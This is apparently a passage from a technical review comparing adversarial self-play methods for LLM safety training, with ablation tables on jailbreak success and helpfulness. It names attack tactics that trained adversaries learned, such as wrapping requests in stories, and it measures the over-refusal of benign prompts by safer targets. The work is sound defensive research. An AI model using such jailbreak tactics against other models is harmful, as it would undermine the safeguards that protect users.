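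Paulus and colleagues argue that this game has exactly one equilibrium. In their argument, the KL penalty gives each attack a single best distribution of replies, however often the adversary sends it. Once those replies are fixed, the adversary also has a single best policy. However, the correct reply depends on whether the seed was harmful or benign, and the target receives only the attack. If the adversary turned a harmful seed and a benign one into the same text, the best reply would depend on how often that text came from each seed. The argument therefore applies to a target that is also given the seed's label, which the trained target isn't. Like the Self-RedTeam theorem, it doesn't show that training reaches the equilibrium.

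AdvGame generates attacks and replies using a moving average of the model weights, an approach taken from Nash-MD, which provably converges in a simplified setting where each reply has its own adjustable probability. Nash-MD trains the current policy against a mixture of that policy and the reference model, and the moving average approximates that mixture with less computation.

The printed formula gives the newest weights a 95% share of the average, which would smooth very little. But Paulus and colleagues call 0.95 a decay rate, which normally means keeping 95% of the old average. The average would then lag about 19 steps behind the newest weights, which fits its large effect better.

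The table shows what happened when they changed one part at a time. The first three columns give attack success, and ArenaHard measures helpfulness.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained target | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 55.5 |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Adversary not trained to win | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
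| No averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |
| GRPO with separate grades | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 51.5 |

Most of the target's improvement seems to come from training on a steady supply of fresh rewrites, rather than from the adversary learning to find better attacks. In the third row, the adversary learned only to produce the right format, and the target still got 82% to 99% of the full improvement on the three safety tests. But the trained adversary did cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 16.6% to 8.5%. Each version was run only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

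Averaging mattered much more. Without it, nearly half of the WildJailbreak attacks succeeded. Paulus and colleagues suggest that models trained on text from their latest weights overfit to recent changes. The xy game doesn't explain the benefit of averaging. If each player there responds to a moving average of the opponent's position that keeps 95% of its old value at each step, simultaneous updates take the players about 20 times as far from the solution in 100 steps, because both react to outdated positions. AdvGame also returns the averaged models at the end of training, so removing the average changes both the training text and the final target model. Testing the latest weights from an averaged run would show how much of the gain comes from the final average alone.

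Averaging had the opposite effect on GRPO, raising attack success from 14.9% to 33.6% on HarmBench and from 31.7% to 63.7% on DAN. This made the target less safe than before training. The result is plausible because GRPO depends more on text from the current policy than a preference loss does.

### AdvGRPO: alternating updates and a trained adversary

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained both the adversary and the target with GRPO. The target was Qwen2.5-7B, and the adversary had either 7 or 14 billion parameters. They first trained the adversary alone on single-message attacks, so that it was already effective when co-training began. They then alternated between the two models, training one for ten steps while keeping the other frozen.

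At first the adversary earned high rewards and the target performed poorly. The target then improved, the two rewards fluctuated as each model adapted, and both levelled off after about 500 steps. The researchers kept the version of the target from when the attack reward began to level off, because further training risked overfitting it to a narrow set of attacks.

They also removed three parts of the method in turn, training each version for 300 steps with three random seeds. The table gives the mean attack success and the standard deviation across seeds.

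| Version of AdvGRPO | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2% | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 22.9 ± 5.8% |
| Turns of one step instead of ten | 6.0 ± 1.8% | 22.9 ± 6.6% | 28.2 ± 5.9% |
| Adversary not trained beforehand | 7.1 ± 1.5% | 32.1 ± 16.9% | 29.4 ± 6.0% |
| Rewards added before normalisation | 5.9 ± 5.0% | 30.4 ± 14.9% | 27.3 ± 4.3% |

Every change made the average worse on these tests, but three seeds are too few to establish by how much. On WildJailbreak, the full method beats the version without adversary pretraining by 10.3 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 10 points. The spread across seeds is perhaps more informative. Without pretraining or separate normalisation, some runs produced a much less safe target than others. The length of the turns seems to matter least. The experiment didn't include simultaneous updates, so it doesn't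 test the contrast seen in the xy game.

Pretraining matters because the adversary's job is harder. It has to discover new attacks, while the target can quickly learn to resist weak ones. If both start untrained, the target soon resists nearly every attack in each group, which leaves both models little to learn from.

A stronger adversary also seems to produce a safer target. With the 14-billion-parameter adversary, attack success fell to 4.7% on HarmBench and 21.2% on WildJailbreak, compared with 8.1% and 31.7% with the smaller one. Each result comes from one run, and the WildJailbreak gap is less than twice what variation between seeds would typically produce.

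### The disagreement over GRPO

Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable for co-training, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found it stable. Their experiments differed in many ways.

| | AdvGame's GRPO version | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary at the start | Not trained to attack | Already trained to attack |
| Order of updates | Both models at every step | Ten steps each in turn |
| Judge | Qwen2.5-32B, one grade per reply | GPT-4.1, several grades for replies and attacks |
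| Adversary's seeds | Harmful and benign | Harmful only |
| Evidence about stability | Rewards of both players | Target's helpfulness on benign requests |

The last row may explain part of the disagreement. Paulus and colleagues saw the target's reward fluctuate and its validation reward decline. Bullwinkel and colleagues called their runs stable because the target stayed helpful, but a target can stay helpful while its safety varies widely. Some of those runs belong to the versions whose WildJailbreak results had standard deviations of about 15 points.

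By their measure, the runs remained stable without adversary pretraining, with one-step turns, or without separate normalisation. So none of these three design choices is necessary by itself, though changing all three at once might have a different effect. The main remaining candidates are the judge and the reward design. Paulus and colleagues say that better rewards or settings might improve GRPO. REINFORCE++, a close relative of GRPO, worked in Self-RedTeam, so policy gradients in general don't seem to be the problem.

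Preference losses still provide a training signal when every attack fails, which may be why AdvGame could start with an adversary that had not learned to attack.

### The disagreement over variety

Liu, Jiang and colleagues report that the adversary's attacks stay varied when the target is trained too. They had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from the end of each run into 35 tactics. Against a frozen target, 86.3% of the attacks used the same tactic, embedding the request in a detailed story or setting. In self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 29.8%.

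They also computed the entropy H of the tactics in bits and converted it to an effective number of tactics, 2^H, which is the number of equally common tactics that would have the same entropy. The effective number was 1.9 against the frozen target and 4.6 in self-play.

AdvGRPO seems to contradict this by concluding that GRPO tends to collapse variety during co-training. But Bullwinkel and colleagues measured that collapse in adversaries trained alone against GPT-4.1, a frozen target, where nearly every attack became a thriller or crime novel. Their result agrees with Self-RedTeam's for frozen targets and is little evidence about targets that learn.

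Tava provides the real counter-evidence. In a direct comparison, updating the target delayed the narrowing by about six iterations but didn't prevent it.

Tava's target took only about 12 training steps for every 128 that the adversary could take, which may explain the difference. By the eighth of twelve rounds, the target preferred the right reply in every training pair checked, but it had not learned to resist the pattern behind those examples. Late in the run, 57% to 65% of the training attacks still succeeded, compared with 51% to 67% against the frozen target.

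Reinforcement learning gives an adversary no incentive to drop its most successful attack until another attack earns more reward. If one attack succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, the target has to reduce the first attack's success rate by more than 10 percentage points before the second earns more. Training the target too may therefore preserve variety only if the target learns fast enough to make old attacks less rewarding than the alternatives. Self-RedTeam trains the adversary and the target in every update, and its adversary's success rate did decline.

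Self-RedTeam's results show that a learning target isn't sufficient to produce varied attacks. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues removed the private reasoning that precedes each message, self-play produced less varied attacks than any other setup, including training against a frozen target. This undercuts their claim that co-training, rather than any particular ingredient, produces the variety. The entropy gap between self-play and the frozen target was also smaller for benign seeds (2.29 and 1.71 bits) than over all seeds (2.20 and 0.90 bits).

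They also present perplexity as evidence that the attacks are new. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, and the original model's perplexity was 24.7 on the trained adversary's attacks and 8.6 on its own attacks. A model usually assigns high probability to its own writing, so almost any change in style would raise the perplexity.

The evidence for the two systems also comes from different measures, mainly tactic labels for Self-RedTeam and embedding distance for Tava's runs. Running Self-RedTeam with several target learning rates and applying both measures would test whether the target's learning speed is the deciding factor.

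### Why the published scores don't rank the systems

The scores listed for AdvGRPO, AdvGame and Self-RedTeam in Bullwinkel and colleagues' paper aren't directly comparable. Bullwinkel and colleagues judged harm with the classifier recommended for each benchmark, but they copied the AdvGame and Self-RedTeam scores from Paulus and colleagues, who used GPT-4o as the judge. The two groups reported different scores even for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B.

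| Test | AdvGame, scored by Paulus and colleagues | AdvGRPO with the larger adversary, scored by Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks | 31.6% → 4.7% | 18.8% → 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak attacks | 69.6% → 8.5% | 85.9% → 21.2% |
| DAN attacks | 36.3% → 10.3% | 39.3% → 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest attacks | 38.6% → 1.2% | 23.7% → 1.7% |
| XSTest benign requests answered | 82.4% → 81.2% | 95.6% → 93.6% |

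AdvGRPO and AdvGame both left the target model almost as willing as before to answer the benign requests in XSTest, which contain alarming words. The target trained with AdvGRPO appears to answer 12 points more than the one trained with AdvGame, but the untrained model's scores in the two evaluations already differed by 13 points.

Comparing the copied figures with AdvGRPO's baseline is especially unfair to Self-RedTeam. It makes it look as though Self-RedTeam lowered attack success on HarmBench only from 18.8% to 16.8% and cut the share of XSTest prompts answered from 95.6% to 82.8%. In the scoring that produced the copied figures, attack success fell from 31.6% to 16.8%, and the share of XSTest prompts answered rose slightly, from 82.4% to 82.8%.

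Comparing each system with its own baseline is better but still doesn't justify a ranking, because the judges may disagree more about some kinds of reply than others. AdvGame also took its seeds from WildJailbreak, while AdvGRPO took its harmful goals from AdvBench, so the WildJailbreak test favours AdvGame. A fair ranking would need one judge to score saved replies from all three targets, ideally with several training runs of each.

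### What the target loses

A target can become safer by refusing more requests, and its answers to ordinary questions can get worse. Paulus and colleagues scored several systems under the same conditions, which makes these results easier to compare. They trained the Llama version of Self-RedTeam themselves from the published code. The benign requests are again harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

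| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: benign requests answered | Qwen2.5-7B: ArenaHard | Llama-3.1-8B: benign requests answered | Llama-3.1-8B: ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55.5 | 98.8% | 33.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 98.4% | 52.2 | 72.8% | 13.6 |
| AdvGame | 94.4% | 61.3 | 69.9% | 41.0 |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 93.6% | 51.5 | 45.6% | 20.7 |

On Llama, safer targets answered fewer benign requests. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 58.6% without training to 11.5%, 6.4% and 1.5% for the three methods, in order. The GRPO version resisted attacks very well but refused more than half of the benign requests.

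Paulus and colleagues attribute Llama's worse results to its adversary, which was less able than Qwen's to make benign requests look suspicious, so the target got less practice at telling them apart from real attacks. Adding such requests from an outside collection might help, though they didn't test this. The problem didn't extend to XSTest, whose harmless requests contain alarming words. AdvGame's Llama target answered slightly more of them than before, 88.0% compared with 84.4%, so it had become suspicious of prompts structured like attacks rather than of alarming words.

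AdvGRPO gives its target benign requests without having the adversary disguise them. The share of disguised benign requests that the target answered fell from 99.2% to 88.8% with the larger adversary, compared with 95.6% with the smaller one.

The quality of the target's ordinary answers depends partly on how training rewards them. Self-RedTeam gives full reward to any harmless answer to a benign request, however poor, while AdvGame rewards the better of two answers and AdvGRPO grades relevance and detail. That may be why Self-RedTeam needs rehearsal and the others don't. For the 14-billion-parameter model, rehearsal brought the chat score back up from 21.0 to 38.1, but it also raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 27.2% to 37.2%.

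The private reasoning seems to cause much of Self-RedTeam's drop in chat quality. Without reasoning or rehearsal, the same Qwen model kept a chat score of 37.7, and only 30.8% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded. But without reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 52.8% of the disguised benign requests, compared with 85.2% when it reasoned first.
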